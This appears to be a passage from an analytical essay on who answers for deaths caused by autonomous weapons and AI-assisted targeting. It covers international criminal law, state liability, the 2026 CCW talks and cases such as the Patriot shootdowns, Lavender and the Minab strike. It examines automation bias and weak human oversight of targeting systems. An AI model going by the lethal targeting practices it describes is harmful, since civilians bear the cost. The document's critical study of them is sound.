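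The ICC considered a commander's distance from his troops in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese rebel movement. In 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president, and they murdered, raped and pillaged there while he mostly stayed in Congo. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. In 2018 three of the five appeal judges acquitted him. They thought the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate crimes in a foreign country, or his claim that he had asked its authorities to investigate. They held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not use hindsight to determine what he might have done. The other two judges would have upheld the conviction.

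Distance would probably be a weaker excuse for a commander of drones than it was for Bemba. He needed witnesses, investigators and another government's cooperation to find out what his soldiers had done. A drone's sensors may have recorded the whole attack. If the recording shows a commander that the drone killed people who were surrendering, she can ground the rest of the fleet with a single order, so she can hardly claim that doing so was impossible. But the recording doesn't let her prevent the first attack, and if the drone can't send it back, she may know less than Bemba did.

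### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

All of this assumes that somebody under the commander's control committed a crime. A machine cannot commit a war crime, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind and today's drones do not have one that a court would recognise. The commander also cannot hand a drone over for trial, even if she can have it retrained or scrapped, as Zając proposes, so half of the test for effective control does not apply to it.

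The commander still has command responsibility for the *people* who use the drone. If an operator deliberately sends it to kill prisoners and her commander finds out and does nothing, he is guilty under that doctrine. But the doctrine applies only if the operator committed a crime. If she honestly believed that the drone would spare anyone who surrendered, she probably committed no crime for which her commander could be responsible, even if he knew that it wouldn't spare them and kept this from her. A prosecutor would then have to charge him with something he did himself.

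Courts could, in theory, extend command responsibility by treating the drone as if it were a soldier. The "should have known" standard in Article 28 of the Rome Statute would then cover a commander who never looked at the test results. But Article 22 requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and forbids extending them by analogy. A defence lawyer would argue, with some justification, for the same caution here, because a commander should be able to find out in advance what she can go to prison for.

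*Command Responsibility* (2021) uses the doctrine in a more promising way, as a guide to designing weapons and the rules for using them. It proposes that "meaningful human control" should mean whatever control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Commanders train their soldiers, set limits for them and correct them, but do not directly control their every action. Under this approach, an army should not field a weapon unless its commanders can do roughly the same with it. This sets a standard for the control commanders should have before they launch the weapon, but it does not make the weapon a subordinate if something goes wrong.

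### The user as the killer

It is simpler to treat an autonomous weapon like any other weapon. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) takes this view, regarding the weapon as a tool and the person who uses it to commit a war crime as the perpetrator. A court trying an artillery officer would ask what she meant to hit and what she knew about the people there, not whether she had effective control over the shell after she fired it.

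The legal scholar Neha Jain has considered a variation on this, in which the user commits the crime through the machine, as someone might commit murder by getting an unsuspecting nurse to inject poison. The Rome Statute covers crimes committed through another person, even one who is not guilty of anything. The analogy is imperfect because a drone is not a person, but Jain raises a more important difficulty that would remain even if it were. The court still has to find that the user had a guilty mind, and the user may not have expected the machine to do what it did.

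Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty only if she acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule applies. She intends a consequence if she means to bring it about or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The International Criminal Court's appeal judges have interpreted these words as requiring virtual certainty. Someone who knows only that a bad result might happen, and goes ahead anyway, is *reckless*, which is normally not enough for guilt.

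On this standard, it is easy to convict the officer who chose a drone because it would not stop for people who surrender, since the deaths were her purpose. It is harder to convict the well-meaning officer who used the same drone but expected the enemy to fight on, because she accepted a danger without believing that anyone would surrender. The commander in Himmelreich's case of the mistaken drone is harder still to convict. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to kill a soldier who has surrendered, but only if the accused knew the facts that made the soldier protected. This commander did not know that the soldiers had surrendered or even, perhaps, that they were there.

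Any general who plans a large artillery campaign knows that some of his shells will kill people they should not, and the laws of war do not make him a murderer for that alone. They forbid him to aim at civilians, to attack indiscriminately, or to accept harm to civilians that is excessive for the military advantage he expects. A prosecutor could argue that the general who approved 200 sorties was virtually certain somebody would die wrongly, since the chance was about 98 percent, but that is different from knowing that a particular attack was criminal.

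A commander who watches his drone kill surrendering soldiers and chooses not to abort the attack poses a small legal problem, because the Rome Statute has no general rule on when failing to act counts as committing a crime. A court would probably treat the launch and the supervision as one attack, which he chose to continue after he learned that the soldiers were surrendering. It would be odd if he could escape conviction because the drone could continue without further input from him.

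### Whether taking a risk is enough

The Yugoslavia tribunal used a broader standard than the ICC. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, the judges held that a person attacks civilians wilfully if he does so recklessly, though carelessness is not enough. Under that standard, a commander could be guilty if she knew there was a serious danger that her weapon would attack civilians and did not care.

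Judges can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In May 1995 Milan Martić, the president of a self-declared Serb republic in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb. The rockets scattered hundreds of small bombs and, at such long range, could not reliably hit a particular target. The tribunal concluded that he had deliberately attacked civilians, whether or not the city contained military targets. Judges might infer the same about a commander who sent a drone into a crowded city knowing that it picked the wrong people half the time. That inference would be much harder to draw if the drone was wrong on 2 percent of its sorties and she had kept it away from houses.

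Marta Bo, a lawyer who has examined the war crime of attacking civilians in connection with autonomous weapons, sees risk-taking as the central problem. The people who develop and use these weapons are more likely to risk killing civilians than to target them deliberately. Their guilt therefore depends largely on whether a court counts recklessness, the acceptance of a known risk, as intent. If it does not, giving a commander more control over the weapon may reduce deaths, but it will not make the commander guilty of those that still happen.

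Most of the philosophers would blame a commander who launched a weapon knowing that its risk exceeded the tolerance level. But under Article 30 she would be guilty of a war crime only if she was virtually certain that deaths would follow.

### The dispute over an accountability gap

In 2015 the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* that fully autonomous weapons would leave nobody legally responsible for many unlawful deaths. They accepted that a person who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a crime would be guilty. But they argued that if the weapon did something its user had not intended, the user would lack the state of mind required for guilt. Command responsibility would not apply either, because a machine is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. Victims would also have trouble suing, since governments and their contractors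 often have immunity and proving a defect in complicated software is expensive.

In 2013, Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the laws of war, argued that a human can still be responsible for a particular attack that no human controls, because people program autonomous weapons and commanders decide to launch them. A commander who launches one where it cannot be used lawfully is accountable for that decision, as she would be with any other weapon.

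This dispute also arises when people choose the target and fire the weapon themselves. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The crew watched the building through their own sensors and fired their own guns, so they had far more control than anyone who launches a Harpy. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none. General Joseph Votel, who announced the findings, said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

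Schmitt's side can fairly point out that machines did not create this gap, since a mistaken attack is rarely a war crime, whoever or whatever made the mistake. Human Rights Watch can reply that autonomy will make such cases more common. A gunship crew at least looks at the target, and investigators can ask what each person saw. If nobody looks, nobody will have the knowledge that Article 30 requires, and an army could reduce its officers' risk of prosecution by giving them less information. This serious objection resembles Sparrow's complaint that autonomous weapons would make it typical for nobody to be responsible for a death, but it depends on people's ignorance rather than on whether the machine chose anything.

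The gap is also narrower than a focus on the ICC would suggest, because countries can punish their own soldiers for less than a war crime. American military law, for example, covers dereliction of duty and manslaughter through culpable negligence. A commander who launches a drone without reading its test results could face such a charge without proof that she wanted to kill civilians. But her own army would have to bring it, and the Kunduz case suggests that it might only reprimand her. Governments could also make the reckless use of an autonomous weapon an international crime. This would be fair to commanders, who could avoid punishment by finding out what the weapon does and keeping it where the danger is low.

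According to SIPRI (2022), a report by Bo and two colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, nobody disputes that humans must remain responsible for autonomous weapons. Diplomats have paid much less attention to how to hold people responsible in practice.

### When the state pays

A state must compensate for its armed forces' violations of the laws of war, even if no soldier is convicted, because their conduct counts as the state's own, including when they exceed their orders. In the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), produced under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, governments affirmed that this applies to wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons. The families of the dead do not have to show that state officials could have restrained the weapon or even knew about it.

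"Effective control" has a different meaning when a state helps a foreign militia. The International Court of Justice treats the militia's conduct as the state's own only if the state effectively controlled the operations in which the violations took place. In 1986 the court found that American funding and training for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not meet this test. So a state is responsible for any violation when it launches an autonomous weapon itself, but if it gives the weapon to a militia, it may be responsible only for supplying it.

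A state is responsible only if it broke international law, and a wrongful death may not involve a violation. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. If they did, and a drone killed a farmer anyway, the state can argue that it broke no rule. The influence that matters is the army's ability to take precautions. The farmer's family need only show that the army as a whole failed to take them, and does not have to find one person who had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the death.

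Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 to make states pay in more cases through what she calls *war torts*. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation instead of punishment. Crootof thinks an autonomous weapon may do something that would be a serious violation of the laws of war even though no human acted intentionally or recklessly. In her view, the state that used the weapon should then be liable, and no one should have to prove that an individual was at fault. She compares this with how modern tort law grew out of the industrial revolution, when machines injured many people and it was often hard to say who was to blame.

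Space law provides a precedent for liability that doesn't depend on control. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation without having to show that anyone could have stopped it from falling there, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars.

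This kind of liability requires almost none of the control that blame requires. The state must have chosen to use the weapon, but it does not matter whether anyone could have prevented the particular death. That seems fair, because the state benefits from the weapon, can spread the cost among its taxpayers and does not go to prison.

Whether payment makes armies more careful depends on the amount. The United States gave the families of those killed in Kunduz about 6,000 dollars for each death. If a drone wrongly kills one person on 2 percent of its sorties, payments of that size cost an average of 120 dollars per sortie, and cutting the rate to 0.2 percent saves only 108 dollars. At 1 million dollars for each death, the same improvement saves 18,000 dollars per sortie, which might well pay for a better sensor. But no one can make a state pay until it accepts such a scheme, and the states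 that use autonomous weapons most have the least financial reason to accept one.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments are now discussing rules for controlling these weapons before anyone dies. On 4 September 2026, the experts meeting under the CCW adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (a transcript of the preparatory meeting), the experts' chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the elements require control and human judgement and give some detail on how people are to exercise them. The elements also require that people be able to understand how a weapon is used and its expected effects in different circumstances, and they include measures on responsibility and accountability.

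These elements do not yet bind anyone. The experts have until 2028 to turn them into an instrument, and governments disagree about whether it should be binding. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs such weapons. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

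Much of the argument has been about the word "human". In December 2025, the draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the American delegation refused to accept "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By September the wording had become "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to attach "human" to both nouns. According to a UN transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier version but said it could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

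The American phrase would change what investigators look for. They could judge a commander's good faith and care by how she prepared for the launch, even if she could not affect the weapon afterwards. "Control" suggests that she must be able to affect it, but does not specify when. According to a UN transcript from the final day, Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, the phrase sets no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control over a weapon throughout its use.

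The more specific measures show more clearly how much influence people would have. Human Rights Watch lists two from the chair's proposals: only a human should be able to change the weapon's targets and the limits of its mission, and it should be possible to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The rule on mission limits seems to have survived, since Türkiye declared on the last day that the relevant paragraph still allows a weapon to act by itself within limits that a human has approved. Such a rule would help investigators a good deal, because they would know that a person had set the limits the weapon was following when it killed someone.

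The July 2026 draft also banned using autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged governments to keep this ban. The ban comes close to making Himmelreich's kind of control a legal duty, since a commander who cannot tell how dangerous the weapon is must not launch it. The ICRC connected the ban with a further requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text no longer mentions any of those four qualities, or the design and development of the weapons, after Russia and the United States insisted on changes. These cuts matter most for designers and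 officials, whose influence comes years before a launch.

The ICRC also wanted a rule that autonomous weapons should never target people, partly because it is hard to see how they could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A second rule would let them attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it is carrying troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a weapon finds it. Under these rules, the commander's choice before the launch would have much more effect on who could be killed, and she would need less control afterwards.

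The draft that governments discussed in March 2026 repeated that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed this but argued that responsibility can mean something only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This warning is fair. A chain of command can help investigators identify whom to question, but they cannot fairly hold those people responsible if none of them could have changed what the weapon did.

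### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but do not have to control it manually.

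The directive's detailed requirements are more demanding. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. The military has to test it under realistic conditions. For most new autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve the project before formal development starts and again before troops receive the weapon. Those who authorise or operate it must use appropriate care and follow the laws of war. People far from the attack exercise most of this control, well before it happens.

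These rules may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse operator-supervised weapons with unsupervised ones.

The directive can make it easier to show that an American officer neglected her duty, though it does not create any war crimes. If she sends a drone outside the area the army tested it for, prosecutors can charge her with dereliction for ignoring a limit she knew about and could follow, even if the drone returns without firing. They do not have to prove she was virtually certain it would kill someone wrongly.

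## Whether operators and commanders can restrain these weapons in practice

An officer can keep a drone inside the area where the army tested it only if she knows where that area ends, is allowed to refuse a mission beyond it, and has another way to do the job. Inquiries into real attacks show that crews and headquarters staff often lack at least one of these three things, though philosophers can stipulate them and army manuals tend to assume them.

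### What restraint requires

A person needs six things to restrain a weapon, whether she acts out of fear or conscience. What each involves depends on whether the weapon is already on its way.

| Condition | Before the launch | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the target | What is likely to be in the area | What the weapon is about to hit |
| Time | Often hours or days | Often seconds |
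| A means of restraint | Grounding the weapon or limiting where it searches | A working link and abort switch |
| Authority | Power to refuse or postpone the mission | Permission to abort without asking anyone |
| An alternative to attacking | Another weapon, another day or no attack | A way to survive if the threat is real |
| Knowledge of when the weapon fails | Relevant test results | Recognising that a known failure is happening now |

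Lacking just one of these can prevent the lieutenant from restraining the weapon. Even with a live video feed and a working abort key, the untrained lieutenant would not have saved the wounded men, because she believed the drone would spare them.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives a shorter list of requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful. And the military must have tested the weapon and trained its operators so that they can control it effectively. Horowitz and Scharre do not require operators to see the target directly or to have much time. They think a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see has meaningful control, even if he has only seconds to decide and must rely entirely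 on sensors and computers. It seems right that he can depend on machines for information and still have control, as long as he has reason to trust his instruments and knows when he shouldn't.

Good control before a launch can make up for having no control afterwards, as with a gun that fires only over empty sea. A supervisor will find it harder to make up for a careless launch, because all six conditions must hold at once, possibly within seconds.

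### A minute to decide

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base, killing both airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The battery's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault the airmen did not know about, and the Patriot crew fired.

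The crew could have held fire, since they launched the missile themselves, but they had about one minute to decide and thought that waiting might kill them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and could not see the full picture of the airspace. Their own battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identity check that all coalition aircraft used. Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on how to spot a false alarm.

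The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. Restraint would therefore have worked, but the crew could not have known this. As in Bentham's case of the stronger threat, the threat of a court martial would hardly have made them wait, because they already faced what looked like a greater danger.

Other people had more time than the crew and were in less danger. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The inquiry also found the rules of engagement too weak to protect friendly aircraft, though the crew had obeyed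 them.

Eleven days later a Patriot shot down an American F-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier, according to The Register (2004). UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reports that Patriots nearly shot down another F-18. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer told the battery to make its launchers ready, without realising that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire once they were. If so, she had the authority and the means to prevent the launch but did not know what her order would do. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

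Shooting down the F-18 is harder to excuse than shooting down the Tornado, because by then senior officers knew that a Patriot could mistake a friendly jet for a missile, and they had authority over every battery in the region. People often learn when a weapon is likely to fail only after it has harmed someone, and only those above the level of a single crew can spread that knowledge quickly.

### When the army chooses the pace

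A Patriot crew has to hurry because a real missile would arrive within about a minute. In other cases, operators have to hurry largely because the army has decided that they should.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that Israeli forces used in Gaza. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army had examined a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10 percent were mistakes, such as people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none at all. The officers also said that many of the attacks hit men at home with their families.

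The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it recommended targets and people carried out the attacks. Formally, its human reviewers had as much control as anyone in the loop could have. They could reject a name, and they had no reason to decide in 20 seconds when the target was a man asleep at home. If Abraham's sources are right, the reviewers lacked time, and therefore information.

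At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could spend 20 minutes on each name and finish in a little over two weeks. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds checking that a person is male will catch almost none of these mistakes. The officers who set the 20-second pace could have restrained the attacks much more effectively than any reviewer.

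American forces faced similar questions after 28 February 2026, when two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. The Pentagon had used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and recommends targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. They said that military records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven then recommended it for attack, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

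As far as anyone has reported, people made the decisions. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, says Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. One team checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams would have nearly half an hour. The time people have to consider each target depends on how many people the military assigns to the work and how many targets it wants to hit that day.

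More time would have helped only if the reviewers had looked in the right place. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated information, but Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Someone who believes that a machine has already checked a target has less reason to check it herself, and may be less able to prevent a mistake than if she had no machine.

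The failure at Minab was an old label on a building. Accuracy tests would not have revealed it, because software that recognised every object perfectly could still have passed the label on unchanged. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures help an officer judge when to distrust the system.

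News reports disagree about how much the people involved could have known. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggests that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. But three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own targeting software to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is true, the officials who set the warnings aside met all six conditions. They had the authority to wait, and new satellite pictures would have shown a school. A junior reviewer who never saw the warnings met few of the conditions.

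Bloomberg also reported that specialists whose job was to prevent civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

At Minab, people could have stopped the attack until they fired the missiles, and perhaps later. A Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had no antenna, so nobody could have contacted it after launch. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times. An operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As the drone approaches, a small onboard Nvidia computer picks the final target, for example propane tanks, which it has been trained to recognise. The Zaporizhzhia drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

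The drone's choice of target does not seem to have caused the deaths. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. If it had reached the propane tanks, it might well have killed more people. The operators had sent an explosive to a petrol station in a city, and could foresee without a video link that people would be there. If the Ukrainian account is right, they had nearly all the control that mattered before the attack and very little during it, so their position is close to that of Zając's commander with a grenade.

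Nvidia confirmed the photographs of the wreckage showed its hardware. It said it does not sell these computers in Russia and cannot track every one that resellers sell. A supplier of a general-purpose part that costs a few hundred dollars has almost no way to restrain a particular drone.

Ukraine has used such weapons too. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. The user of such a weapon can restrain it only by choosing the area and the time. That may be enough in a field where only enemy soldiers could be, although soldiers who surrender there cannot make the drones stop.

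If people have to exercise control before the launch, armies need a way to make that control meaningful. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an *advance control directive*, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would first work with the weapon in trials and simulations. Engineers would slow down simulations of very fast weapons so that commanders could examine each decision. They would also speed up simulations of slow weapons, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, because people stop paying attention when nothing happens. The commanders would then authorise specific actions in advance and answer for them.

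This would give commanders time and knowledge that no supervisor has during an attack. However, a directive becomes less reliable the more the battlefield differs from the simulation. Its information can also go out of date, as it did in Minab. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous weapons will be predictable enough for this approach. The comparison with patients is also imperfect, because a patient's directive covers her own body and a commander's covers other people's.

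### Why operators follow the machine

An operator may meet every condition in the table and still do whatever the machine recommends. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available information should have led to a different choice.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference.

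The participants were members of the public, and military training might change the result in either direction. The pattern is still worrying for armies, because a short course could move an operator from distrust to overconfidence. Patriot instructors taught their crews to trust the system and said little about false alarms, leaving them with roughly the kind of partial knowledge that the experiment suggests is risky.

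*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes two experiments, one in a laboratory and one online, with more than 500 participants. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the aftermath of drone strikes, and urged them to treat the simulation as real. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol that marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. When one image reappeared without its symbol, they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, which participants didn't know was random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final answers were right only about 50 percent of the time, no better than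 chance.

The participants had seen the evidence, had the authority to ignore the robot and could choose not to fire. But they did not know when the robot would fail, which in this case was half the time. A warning about this would presumably have helped them a good deal. The experiment therefore shows only that operators often don't resist a machine when they have no idea how reliable it is, not that they can't.

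Following a machine is sometimes reasonable. If a system is right 90 percent of the time and a reviewer's own quick judgment is right 70 percent of the time, she will make fewer mistakes by agreeing with it whenever they differ, unless she can tell when it is wrong. It would be unfair to call her biased or to blame her for an error she had no way to notice. But then her approval adds nothing, and the army should not present it as a safeguard. If most people in her position would have done what she did, whoever designed her role could probably have prevented the mistake more easily than she could.

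### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much an operator contributes. They use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an outcome Z can take several values z, each with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The result is in bits. An outcome as uncertain as a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In their weapon example, Z is whether the weapon attacks an object, and Y is whether the machine classifies that object as a target. H(Z/Y) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the machine's classification. The human's share of *causal responsibility* is

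Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y) / H(Z)

The operator's share is 0 if the machine's classification leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, and 1 if it provides no information about the outcome. In more complicated systems, Y stands for everything the automation does, including what its sensors detect.

Suppose that a machine recommends attacking half the objects it finds. The operator follows its advice 90 percent of the time and departs from it at random in the other 10 percent, perhaps because he is bored and sometimes presses the wrong key. An attack then happens with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation still has a 10 percent chance of guessing the outcome wrongly, so

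H(Z/Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47

His share is about 0.47 (0.47 / 1). By this measure he is responsible for almost half of what happens, though he added no judgment and made the decisions less accurate. If the machine was right 99 percent of the time, his random departures reduced that to about 89 percent (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1).

A careful colleague with the same machine never attacks against its advice, and she rejects one in 100 of its recommendations to attack, each time because she sees people surrendering. Her share is only about 0.04, even though her rejections save lives. An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would have a share of 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict exactly what he would do.

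The measure therefore shows how far the machine's output predicts the result, not whether the person's contribution was any good or what she could have done. The commander who watched his drone kill surrendering soldiers, with a working abort key in front of him, went along with the machine. If he always did so, his share would be 0, even though he had all the influence he needed to stop it. Douer and Meyer describe their measure as one of causal responsibility, averaged over many future cases, so they do not claim it settles who is to blame for a particular death.

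The measure is more informative when the operator is sensible. In their weapon example, Douer and Meyer assume that she knows how good the machine is, has her own independent source of information and combines it with the machine's in the best possible way. Her share then depends mostly on whether she or the machine is better at telling targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive to the difference as she is, her share falls below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is between 40 and 60 percent if both are good and between 60 and 80 percent if both are poor, since a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

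Her share also rises if she and the machine's designers disagree strongly about how bad it is to hit the wrong target. It can then reach 40 to 50 percent, even with a machine three times as sensitive as she is. This suggests that an operator who cares much more about civilians than the designers did can have real influence, but only if her superiors let her use it.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because that person may have hardly any effect on the outcome. Their calculation gives the operator the same share of responsibility whether a weapon waits for approval or attacks unless somebody stops it, even though only the second kind would attack if the operator fell asleep. The calculation ignores time, and the difference between these weapons matters most when time is short.

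Armies could still use the measure to find approval steps that do nothing. If the reviewers' share in a targeting office's records is almost zero, either the system is very good or nobody is really checking it. An army could find out which by adding known mistakes to the list, such as the address of a school, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch none, it would be hard to justify blaming one of them for missing a real mistake.

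### Blame for the nearest person

People often blame the nearest person for what an automated system does. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

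One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' mistakes. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but the automation had left them badly prepared to take over.

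Elish's cases are histories, so they show that blame can be misplaced in this way, but not how often. Her idea can also be overused. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, although Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she had failed in a duty she could have performed. She deserved some blame, but the people who had made a bored human the car's last safeguard still warranted scrutiny.

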